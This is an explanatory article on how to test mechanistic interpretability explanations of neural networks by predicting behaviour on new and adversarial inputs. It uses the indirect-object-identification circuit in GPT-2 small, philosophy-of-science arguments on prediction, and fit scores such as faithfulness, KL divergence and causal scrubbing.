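# Testing mechanistic explanations by predicting model behaviour on new and adversarial inputs

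## What a mechanistic explanation is and what it predicts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A trained network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the network does well on its training data. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, and the engineers who ran the training do not know what it is. A mechanistic explanation is an attempt to describe which internal parts of the network compute an output, and how. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this approach with behavioural study, which records only the network's inputs and outputs.

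Anyone can check a mechanistic explanation against a network's behaviour. If the network reaches its answers by a certain procedure, that procedure determines what it should output on sentences nobody has tried, including sentences on which the procedure gives a wrong answer. Following a real example requires some familiarity with the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models.

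### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. For each token in the text the transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries. It begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer then adds to it:

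vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + MLP output

Because layers only add to the vector, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each part reads from the stream, so a part in layer 3 can pass information to a part in layer 9.

Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better the match, the more attention the head pays to that position. The head then adds a blend of information from the positions it attends to into the stream. One pair of matrices determines where a head attends and another determines what it copies, so the two can be studied separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.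 Each layer also has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) after its heads, which processes each position separately and moves no information between them. The MLP expands the vector at each position into a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result.

At the last position, the network converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

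In the running example, the behaviour to explain is GPT-2 small's consistent preference for the right name over a wrong one. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates, in both orders of the names, with slots for names, places and things. They measured the model's preference as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, enough to make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

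### Features, circuits and ablation

Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, much work looks for features to use in explanations instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the vectors it computes on a given input) that stands for a recognisable property of the input, such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causal, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes the associated behaviour.

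One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. In its standard form, training minimises

squared error of the rebuilt vector + λ × total size of the coefficients

where a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer directions at a time. A dictionary eight times as wide as GPT-2 small's residual stream would hold 6,144 directions, with only a small fraction in use for any one token. The directions come without names. A person, or another language model, reads the passages on which a direction is most active and writes a description.

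A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLP layers or features. Testing whether the subset is sufficient for the task requires running it with the rest of the network switched off. Switching off a component is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

- **Zero ablation** sets the component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value: later components may depend on the ordinary average of what they receive, and zero removes that as well.
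- **Mean ablation** substitutes the component's average over some reference set of inputs. It erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. In every IOI sentence some name occurs twice, and an average over IOI sentences would preserve that very fact. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names.
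- **Resample ablation** substitutes the component's activation on another input. The component then carries realistic information about the wrong sentence.

The procedure is usually called activation patching when the experimenter chooses the other input to differ in one respect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupted run on a prompt without the relevant information, and a third run in which one component's activation is copied from one of those runs into the other. Putting the corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. They also warn that different forms of ablation can produce different circuits for the same network and task.

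### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the attention heads that influenced the parts they had already identified. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes and a three-step algorithm.

1. **Detect the name that occurs twice.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and add to the stream a signal that the name is a repeat, together with its position. Another group, the induction heads, supplies the same signal by a longer route, through the token that follows the first "John".
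2. **Suppress attention to it.** At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) read this signal and alter the queries of the heads in step 3, so that those heads attend less to both occurrences of "John".
3. **Copy the remaining name.** Name mover heads, also at the end of the sentence, attend to the names in the text and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is "Mary".

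Other heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Backup name mover heads normally contribute little, but they take over the copying if someone removes the regular name movers.

The account is quantitative in one place. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and Wang and colleagues summarised their joint effect as

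logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is the true one and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is the true one, 0 if it is for an unrelated name, and −1 if it is for the other name in the sentence. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal.

The explanation is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout and studied them only briefly, and they did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. These gaps matter little for describing the sentences they studied, but may matter a great deal for predicting behaviour on other sentences, since nobody knows what the unexamined parts will do there.

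### Forecasts about interventions and forecasts about inputs

The word "prediction" is ambiguous in this field. In machine learning it usually means a model's output, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes that sense from a claim that an investigator makes about the model in advance. These claims come in two kinds, and the three-step account supports both.

An intervention prediction is a forecast of what happens when someone changes an internal component. For example, a researcher can run GPT-2 small on a sentence in which Mary is the giver, record the output of the S-inhibition heads, and patch it into the run on the original sentence. The patched output marks "Mary" as the repeated name, so if the account is right, the name movers should attend to "John". The formula gives a logit difference of −3.30, but Wang and colleagues fitted it to six interventions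 of this type, including this one, so the figure summarises known results. The formula would give a forecast for sentences outside the fit.

An input prediction is a forecast of what the unmodified network outputs on an input not used to form the explanation. For example, in "Alice and Peter found a ring at the museum. Alice gave it to", "Alice" appears twice, so the network should prefer "Peter". We can check this from the logits alone, without examining the network's internals. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, observe that interpretability researchers often test their explanations by intervention but rarely by predicting outputs on unseen inputs. They propose such prediction as a goal in its own right.

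An explanation can be supported by patching experiments and still fail to predict the network's output on new inputs. Patching a head shows what the output depends on only for the sentences in the experiment. A new sentence may activate heads that were inactive on all of those sentences, and an explanation that omits them can predict the wrong output even if everything it asserts is correct. Someone can also predict the output without knowing the mechanism. For example, a person who believed that the network always outputs the name mentioned only once would correctly predict "Peter" while knowing nothing about heads.

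A count of correct forecasts therefore means little by itself. An explanation should instead be judged by its predictive power, which is how much better the forecasts are with it than without it. Barez and colleagues give one way to measure this, using people as the forecasters. One group sees the explanation and a second group does not. Both groups predict the network's behaviour on held-out inputs, and the score is the first group's accuracy minus the second's.

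A circuit can also produce predictions without a human, since one can run it alone and read its logits. Running the IOI circuit alone requires replacing the heads outside it with average activations, which Wang and colleagues computed separately for each template and word position. A sentence with a different structure has no such averages, so the circuit's output there is undefined until someone chooses a new reference set. The three steps in English are easier to apply to new sentences, but they give only the favoured name, not the size of the preference.

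### One prompt or a whole class

An explanation also predicts more when it is meant to cover more inputs. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single query from circuits for a task, which researchers find by combining measurements over a dataset of examples. A single-query circuit is now often presented as an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their influence on each other and on the output. Such a graph may explain very well why "Mary" was the top prediction for one sentence, but it implies nothing about the next sentence unless someone adds the claim that the same parts will do the same work there. Adding that claim turns the graph into an input-general account, one meant to hold for a whole class of inputs.

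The added claim can be false even within the IOI task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time, by finding which signals from earlier components made each head attend where it did. The circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, with the heads receiving different signals for "John and Mary" than for "Mary and John". A single circuit for the task may therefore be a blend of several mechanisms.

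An explanation meant to hold across inputs should state which class of inputs it covers, but a difference in connections between circuits is, on its own, poor evidence that the class is too wide. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections, yet a circuit from one group of words generally worked on the other groups too. Two circuits with different connections may therefore perform the same computation, and running each on the other's inputs tests whether they do. This does not contradict Franco and colleagues, whose clusters differ in the signals passing between components, a finer level than Makou and colleagues examined.

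### Three kinds of new input

Unseen inputs vary widely in difficulty. The easiest are new samples from the same templates. With 15 templates, two name orders and a list of 100 first names, there are 297,000 combinations even before choosing a place or a thing, so researchers will have read almost none of the possible sentences. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the circuit and always answers with the name mentioned once will be right about 99% of the time, so an explanation can add almost nothing.

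Out-of-distribution inputs come from outside the range of the earlier data. For example, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to accept or reject bracket strings such as "(())" and "(()", chosen so that the rules "the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal" and "the brackets nest properly" always agreed. A string like ")(" satisfies the first rule and breaks the second. No such string occurs in training, and whether a network accepts it shows which rule the network follows.

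An input to a language model can be within the model's training distribution but outside the distribution of inputs used to form an explanation. GPT-2 small was trained on a huge collection of web pages, and a story with three friends in it, or with a remark about Mary between the two sentences, is ordinary English compared with that data. But such a story doesn't fit the templates from which Wang and colleagues formed their explanation. If a prediction fails on an input like this, the explanation is probably at fault.

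A derived adversarial input is built from the explanation itself so that, if the explanation is right, the network errs in a specified way. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary a second time before John gives away the drink, both names are repeated. Step 1 then flags both, step 2 suppresses both, and step 3 has no single remaining name to copy, although any reader still knows that the drink goes to Mary. The network's preference for "Mary" should therefore shrink, and on some sentences the network should prefer "John". Wang and colleagues built an attack this way.

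Most adversarial examples in machine learning come from search rather than from an explanation of how the network works. An attacker tries many changes to an input, often using an optimisation algorithm to guide the search, and keeps those that make the network fail. This shows that the network has a weakness, but it isn't evidence for or against an explanation, because the search would have kept any failure it found. The resulting sentence might still be identical to one derived from an explanation. Wang and colleagues thought their own examples were simple enough for someone to find without the circuit, given enough effort. The evidence for an explanation comes from using it to predict beforehand which sentences will make the network fail and which very similar sentences will not.

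## Arguments for testing on unseen inputs

Suppose two researchers arrive at the same explanation of how GPT-2 small picks a name. One wrote it to fit the network's outputs on 500 sentences. The other wrote it after reading the outputs on 250 of those sentences, then correctly predicted the outputs on the remaining 250. Both now have the same 500 outputs, so it is not obvious that the second researcher has a better reason to believe the explanation.

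### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates results its author already knew and predicts results nobody had yet checked. They have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether prediction deserves more credit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts, William Whewell argued that a theory that predicted a surprising result could not have done so by luck and so had to be true. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

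Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. His theory could accommodate anything, so it could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. Both feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced away from it. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse, and finding no displacement would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory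 people would have expected a different result.

An explanation of a neural network, like Adler's explanations, can be made to fit any result. Suppose someone claims that a certain attention head copies the name "Mary", and tests this by ablating the head. They can take a fall in the model's preference for "Mary" as confirmation, but if the preference stays the same, they can say a backup head took over. Neither result is evidence for the claim, because it fits both. Wang and colleagues reported backup heads in GPT-2 small, but they also listed them, which makes their claim refutable. Removing the listed heads along with the regular ones should largely eliminate the preference.

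Popper's argument does not settle the case of the two researchers, because their explanations are identical and equally risky. John Maynard Keynes thought that in such cases it made no difference whether the theory or the data came first. In his view, predictions look impressive because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and those grounds make the theory credible.

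Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, also see no advantage for prediction when the two theories are the same, but they find one in other cases. They imagine two scientists, Penny, who forms a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie, who forms hers on all of it. Real data are noisy, so a good theory almost never fits them perfectly. A theory that fits too closely has probably absorbed some of the noise and will do worse on new data, a fault known as overfitting. One standard estimate of how well a model will predict, the Akaike information criterion, corrects for this:

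estimated predictive accuracy = log probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Anyone who can compute this score for both theories does not need to ask who predicted what. Without the scores, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie's close fit is no such evidence.

Interpretability researchers can rarely compute such a score, because they choose the templates, the form of ablation and when to stop searching, and nobody knows how to count those choices as parameters. A network's outputs contain no measurement error, but a search for the best-fitting circuit may still settle on one that fits the peculiarities of the few hundred sentences used. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. Correct predictions on new sentences are evidence against overfitting,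 and they don't require a parameter count.

Accommodated results can still be evidence. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of a class's average test score. Someone who calculates it constructs the statement "the mean score is x" to fit the scores, yet the scores are excellent evidence for that statement. Similarly, nobody needs a new experiment to believe that the average logit difference of 3.56 describes the IOI sentences Wang and colleagues used.

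### Severe tests and likelihoods

Mayo's own criterion is severity. A test is severe to the extent that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if the hypothesis were false. The class average passes a severe test, because a wrong average would not match the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contrasting case, a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so a correlation picked out afterwards had not passed a severe test. A researcher who ablates every head in a network and writes an explanation around the few with the largest effects runs the same risk. Mayo (2000) holds that judging evidence in scientific practice requires empirical information about how the data were produced. For a circuit, that would include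 how many candidates the researcher tried and on which inputs.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference between an easy test and a severe one. Write the odds on an explanation as the probability that it is true divided by the probability that one of its rivals is. After an observation,

new odds = old odds × P(outcome given the explanation) / P(outcome given the rivals)

Suppose the predicted outcome has a probability of 0.9 if the explanation is true. Under the rival explanations, its probability is 0.8 on one test input and 0.05 on another.

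| Probability under explanation and rivals | Effect on the odds if the forecast comes true | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | × 1.125 | × 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | × 18 | × 0.105 |

Starting from even odds, one success on the easy input raises the probability of the explanation from 50% to 53%, while one success on the hard input raises it to 95%. Matching one success on a hard input takes 25 on easy inputs, and even that assumes the 25 are independent. Sentences from one template are not independent, because whatever makes the forecast right on one tends to make it right on the others. The hard input also puts a false explanation at greater risk, since a failure there cuts the odds to about a tenth.

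Ordinary IOI sentences are an extremely easy test. The three-step account and the bare rule "the network prints the name mentioned once" predict the same name on all of them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a million more such sentences would barely change the odds between the two explanations. A new input helps decide between rival explanations only to the extent that they predict different outputs on it.

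### Finding inputs on which the rivals disagree

Vision scientists have a systematic way of looking for such inputs. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) wanted to know which of several image-recognition networks best models human vision. Ordinary test images were little help because accurate networks agree on nearly all of them, so the researchers constructed images on which two networks disagreed, called controversial stimuli, and asked people what they saw. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, a person's answer counts against at least one of them.

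For networks A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the score to maximise is the smallest of four numbers:

- the probability A assigns to a 7 being in the image
- 1 minus the probability A assigns to a 3
- the probability B assigns to a 3
- 1 minus the probability B assigns to a 7

If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.15 to a 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.8. If both networks confidently classify the image as a 7, the score is near zero. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

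They compared nine networks in this way, showing 30 people 720 synthesised images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The network that best matched people's judgements overall had learned what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, the networks that had learned only to tell digits apart did better, so a test limited to familiar images would have ranked a different network first. Images synthesised to compare two of these networks with each other often looked like no digit at all, so people's answers counted against both. No network predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

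The same method can test explanations of a network, with the explanations in place of the competing networks and the network under study in place of the human viewers. The bracket string ")(" from the experiment by Li and colleagues is a very simple controversial stimulus, because a network's classification of it counts against either the counting rule or the nesting rule. An experimenter can't adjust the words of a longer text by small amounts, the way one adjusts pixels, but Golan and colleagues point out that one can also search a large existing collection for inputs with high scores.

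A search for adversarial inputs should stay within the class of inputs that the explanation claims to cover. An unrestricted search may drift towards gibberish, and a wrong prediction on gibberish does not count against an explanation that claims only to cover English sentences about two people and a gift. Even within the class, the search may find no input that distinguishes two explanations, because they can describe different mechanisms and still predict the same output on every input.

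### Several circuits with the same outputs

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense. They chose networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations one by one. The main example was an MLP with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

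First they listed every possible circuit in this network and ran each with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron in it a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

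They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network, by writing down two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. Neurons passed the intervention test if changing them always had the same effect on the output as changing the step in the algorithm. Both algorithms could be matched to the network this way, in 159 different ways altogether.

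The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute more logic functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The largest network they tried, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

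These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. XOR is also an unusually permissive task, since it has only four possible inputs apart from noise. Still, the example shows why predicting outputs on new inputs cannot always decide between mechanisms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The intermediate steps differ but the answers are the same on all four inputs, so predicting the output cannot distinguish between them.

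An obvious remedy is to test more than those four inputs, since circuits that agree on 0 and 1 might disagree on 0.3 or 10. Sometimes they do, but the disagreements don't always show which circuit is better. In a small XOR network trained on noisy inputs, the two leading candidate circuits matched the full network about equally well, both under added noise and when an input of 1 was changed to 10, far outside the training range. When the same kind of network was trained only on clean inputs, the leading candidates did differ, but one matched the network better under noise and the other did better on the enlarged inputs. Interventions can provide more evidence, and in the noise-trained network they slightly favoured one of the two tied circuits. But they can also leave many candidates, since all 159 placements in the experiment by Méloux and colleagues passed the intervention test.

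Testing predictions on new inputs can refute an explanation, but it can't single out one mechanism. A failed prediction counts against every explanation that implied it, while a successful one supports them all, including any that nobody has thought of, and leaves their relative odds unchanged. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. On that view, a prediction from the network's internals can be useful even without a correct causal story. The choice of mechanism matters more to someone who plans to edit the network, because two circuits with the same outputs can imply changes to different parts.

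### A test procedure

The arguments so far imply a fairly specific experimental design. In the running example, the derived adversarial input inserts the remark "Mary was in a good mood", which should weaken the network's preference for "Mary" as the recipient.

1. Turn the explanation into a procedure that takes an input and returns a forecast without access to the network's output. Two people who apply it to the same sentence should get the same answer. "The preference should shrink" is too vague. "The logit difference will fall by at least half" is definite, although the tester has to choose the threshold and the explanation doesn't supply one.
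2. Choose inputs on which the explanation and its best rivals disagree, and pair each with a control input that is as similar as possible but for which the explanation implies no failure. Here the control could be "Everyone was in a good mood". If the preference collapses on the control as well, the cause is probably the interruption and not the repeated name.
3. Write down the forecasts, and the results that would count as a refutation, before running the network. Popper insisted on agreeing such criteria beforehand, because otherwise the theory's supporters can reinterpret any result in its favour. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, quote the view that passing off an accommodation as a prediction is a form of dishonesty akin to fabricating results.
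4. Ask a second forecaster to predict the same outputs from behaviour alone. This can be a person or a statistical model, and it should have seen all the inputs and outputs that were available to the authors of the explanation.
5. Run the network on every input, including the controls, and score both forecasters on the complete set.

The comparison in step 4 matters because raw accuracy depends so heavily on how easy the inputs are. A skill score corrects for this:

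skill = (accuracy with the explanation − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The baseline is the accuracy of the forecaster who saw only behaviour, and the score is the share of that forecaster's errors that the explanation removes. Suppose the test has 200 sentences, half of them controls. The forecaster without the explanation gets 140 right (70%), and the procedure from step 1 gets 170 right (85%). The explanation has cut the errors from 60 to 30, so the score is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means the explanation did not improve accuracy, and a negative score means it made the forecasts less accurate.

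Barez and colleagues measure the difference between the two accuracies, which is 15 points whether the explanation lifts accuracy from 50% to 65% or from 84% to 99%. The skill score divides this difference by the baseline's error rate, giving 0.3 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. This division causes problems when the baseline rarely errs. On 100 ordinary IOI sentences with a baseline of 99%, a single sentence decides whether the skill score is 0 or 1, and with a perfect baseline the formula divides by zero. Including enough inputs on which the baseline errs avoids this, and the search for controversial inputs helps to find them.

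The meaning of the score also depends on the baseline. Beating a forecaster that always gives the most common answer is easy, and it isn't evidence that knowledge of the mechanism helped. The fair baseline is the best forecaster that someone could build with similar effort from the model's behaviour alone.

### When a forecast fails

When a forecast fails, a defender of the explanation can reply that the explanation was right and something else went wrong, because no forecast follows from an explanation alone. To get from the three steps to a forecast about the sentence with "Mary was in a good mood", one must also assume that the network registers "Mary" as the same name in both places, that the extra sentence doesn't bring other heads into play, and that the MLP layers don't compensate. If the preference for "Mary" stays as strong as before, at least one of the three steps or these auxiliary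 assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which.

The objection is correct, and the likelihood calculation already accounts for it. A true explanation might give the predicted outcome a probability of only 0.9, because an auxiliary assumption may fail, or 0.6 if those assumptions are more doubtful. If rival explanations still give it 0.05, the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 means that a success multiplies the odds by 12 instead of 18, and a failure multiplies them by 0.42 instead of 0.105. Doubtful assumptions weaken the test in both directions, so someone who discounts failures for this reason has to discount successes too. It helps to check the assumptions before the test. Anyone can look up how the network divides "Mary" into tokens, and the control sentences show whether an interruption alone disrupts the network's behaviour.

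Blaming an auxiliary assumption after a failure is sometimes legitimate. The British eclipse expeditions of 1919 produced three sets of results, one of which appeared to contradict Einstein. The astronomers discarded it, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends the decision because the claim about the mirror had passed a severe test, although the historical evidence for that claim is disputed. Chemists who believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston had a much worse excuse for the finding that some substances gain weight as they burn. They proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, which fitted nothing else known about matter. Popper observed that such a rescue is always possible but lowers the theory's scientific standing. A defender who blames the MLP layers for a failed forecast should therefore say on which other sentences those layers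 will interfere, so that someone can check the claim.

Some of these excuses don't work for an input-general account. The claim that three steps determine the output on a whole class of sentences includes the claim that no other part of the network overrides them there. If another head overrides them on sentences with an extra remark, the account is false as stated, even if every head in it does what the account describes. It may be sensible to narrow the claim to a smaller class of sentences, but researchers then need fresh sentences for the next test, because they used the ones where the account failed to draw the new boundary.

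## Scores that measure how well an explanation fits

Few published explanations come with predictions recorded in advance. Most come with a fit score, which measures how closely the explained part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Researchers usually compute this score on inputs similar to those they used to form the explanation, so a high score mostly shows that the explanation fits the kind of data it was based on. A score of 95% also depends on what counts as 0%, the type of ablation and how the researchers averaged over inputs.

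### Four common scores

A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, so lower is better. Loss recovered places the explanation on a scale between an ablated network and the full one:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss under the explanation) / (ablated loss − full-model loss)

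Researchers usually score a sparse autoencoder by the loss it recovers, which is the share of the loss increase from ablation that its reconstructions avoid. They replace the activation vectors at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, run the later layers as normal, and measure the loss on ordinary text. For the ablated loss, they replace the same vectors with zeros or with their average. Suppose the full model's loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstructions is 3.1. If ablation raises the loss to 5.0, the autoencoder recovers 95%. If a less damaging ablation raises it only to 3.5, the same autoencoder recovers 80%. Neither figure depends on the descriptions that people attach to the autoencoder's directions, so the score can be high even if every description is wrong.

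For circuits, researchers more often use the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, because a circuit is supposed to explain one task and not all of the model's text prediction:

faithfulness = (circuit's mean difference − ablated mean difference) / (full model's mean difference − ablated mean difference)

When Wang and colleagues ran their IOI circuit alone, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. If a fully ablated network's average difference is zero, the circuit's faithfulness is 87%. The score can exceed 100% because a circuit that omits, for instance, the negative name movers may produce a larger difference than the full model.

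KL divergence compares the circuit's whole probability distribution with the model's. For one input it is

KL = sum over tokens of (model's probability × log(model's probability / circuit's probability))

The KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is then 0.23 nats, even though both prefer "Mary". Swapping the model and circuit in the formula gives 0.31, so a paper has to state which direction it uses. Researchers use KL mainly for circuits, including as the quantity to minimise in automatic circuit searches. Unlike loss, it measures agreement with the model rather than with the right answer, so a circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes to score well.

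Interchange intervention accuracy applies to explanations that specify an intermediate quantity and where the network stores it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind such tests, treating an explanation as an algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's low-level details. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that a certain group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. The experimenter takes a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. In the algorithm, replacing the base's 1 + 2 with the source's 4 + 5 gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then copies the neurons' activations from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network outputs 12.

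interchange intervention accuracy = matching outputs / pairs of inputs tested

Neurons that have no effect would leave the output at 6 and fail the test. But if the network only had to output whether the total is even, those neurons would pass, because the base answer (6) and the expected answer (12) are both even. On yes-or-no tasks, researchers therefore need to compare the score with that of neurons that have no effect. A low score is also ambiguous, because the algorithm may be right and the chosen neurons wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong matches between algorithm and network may miss a structure that exists.

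### Causal scrubbing

Loss recovered, faithfulness and KL can show that a head matters for a task, but they don't depend on what the researcher believes the head computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests both the claim that the head matters and the claim about what it computes, and gives the whole explanation a single score. The method measures how well the network would perform if it relied only on the properties of the input that the explanation names.

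1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Match each node to the part of the network that supposedly computes it.
2. Choose a reference input from the dataset. Give every path through the network its own copy of the input, so that different parts can run on different inputs.
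3. Replace every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on a randomly chosen input.
4. Replace every activation that supposedly represents a quantity with its value on another random input, chosen so that the quantity is the same as on the reference input. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, working back towards the input.
5. Compare the resulting output with the right answer for the reference input. Repeat for many reference inputs, average the loss, and convert it into loss recovered.

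Step 4 distinguishes the method from ordinary ablation, which leaves the circuit itself untouched. Redwood Research preferred resampling over zero or mean ablation, partly because fixing a component at one value removes variation that later parts of the model may depend on.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The transformer classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. According to the researchers' explanation, it reads the string from right to left and applies two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and an opening bracket at the start of the string. The nesting test requires that, at every point, the part of the string read so far has at least as many closing brackets as opening ones. One head in the first layer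 calculates the proportion of opening brackets to the right of each position. The MLP layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results, two later heads carry the count result to the output, and another later head carries the nesting result.

If the reference input is the balanced string "()()", causal scrubbing might take the output of a count head from "())(", which passes the count test but fails the nesting test. It might take the nesting head's output from "()))", which passes the nesting test but fails the count test. Both strings are unbalanced, but each passes the test for which its activation is used. If the explanation is right, the network should still output "balanced" with these activations substituted.

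Redwood Research scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the full network's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is 4.30, its loss when the correct answers are shuffled randomly among the strings.

| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads carry the two results | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, and how the network computes the count result | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same as the first row, and how the network computes the nesting result | 0.68 | 84% |
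| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific, because a more specific claim allows more replacements. Testing the full explanation combines activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run. The claim that everything in the network matters allows no replacements and scores 100%, so readers can learn little from a score unless they also know how specific the explanation is.

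The choice of zero point also inflates the scores. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of 0.57. With that program as the 0% mark, the first row of the table falls from 93% to 48%, and the full explanation falls from 72% to about −113%. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the network is very confident in its answers and each error that the replacements cause adds a lot to the loss. Recalibrating its confidence would probably reduce the loss a good deal, but the 72% still can't be read as the share of the network that the researchers understood.

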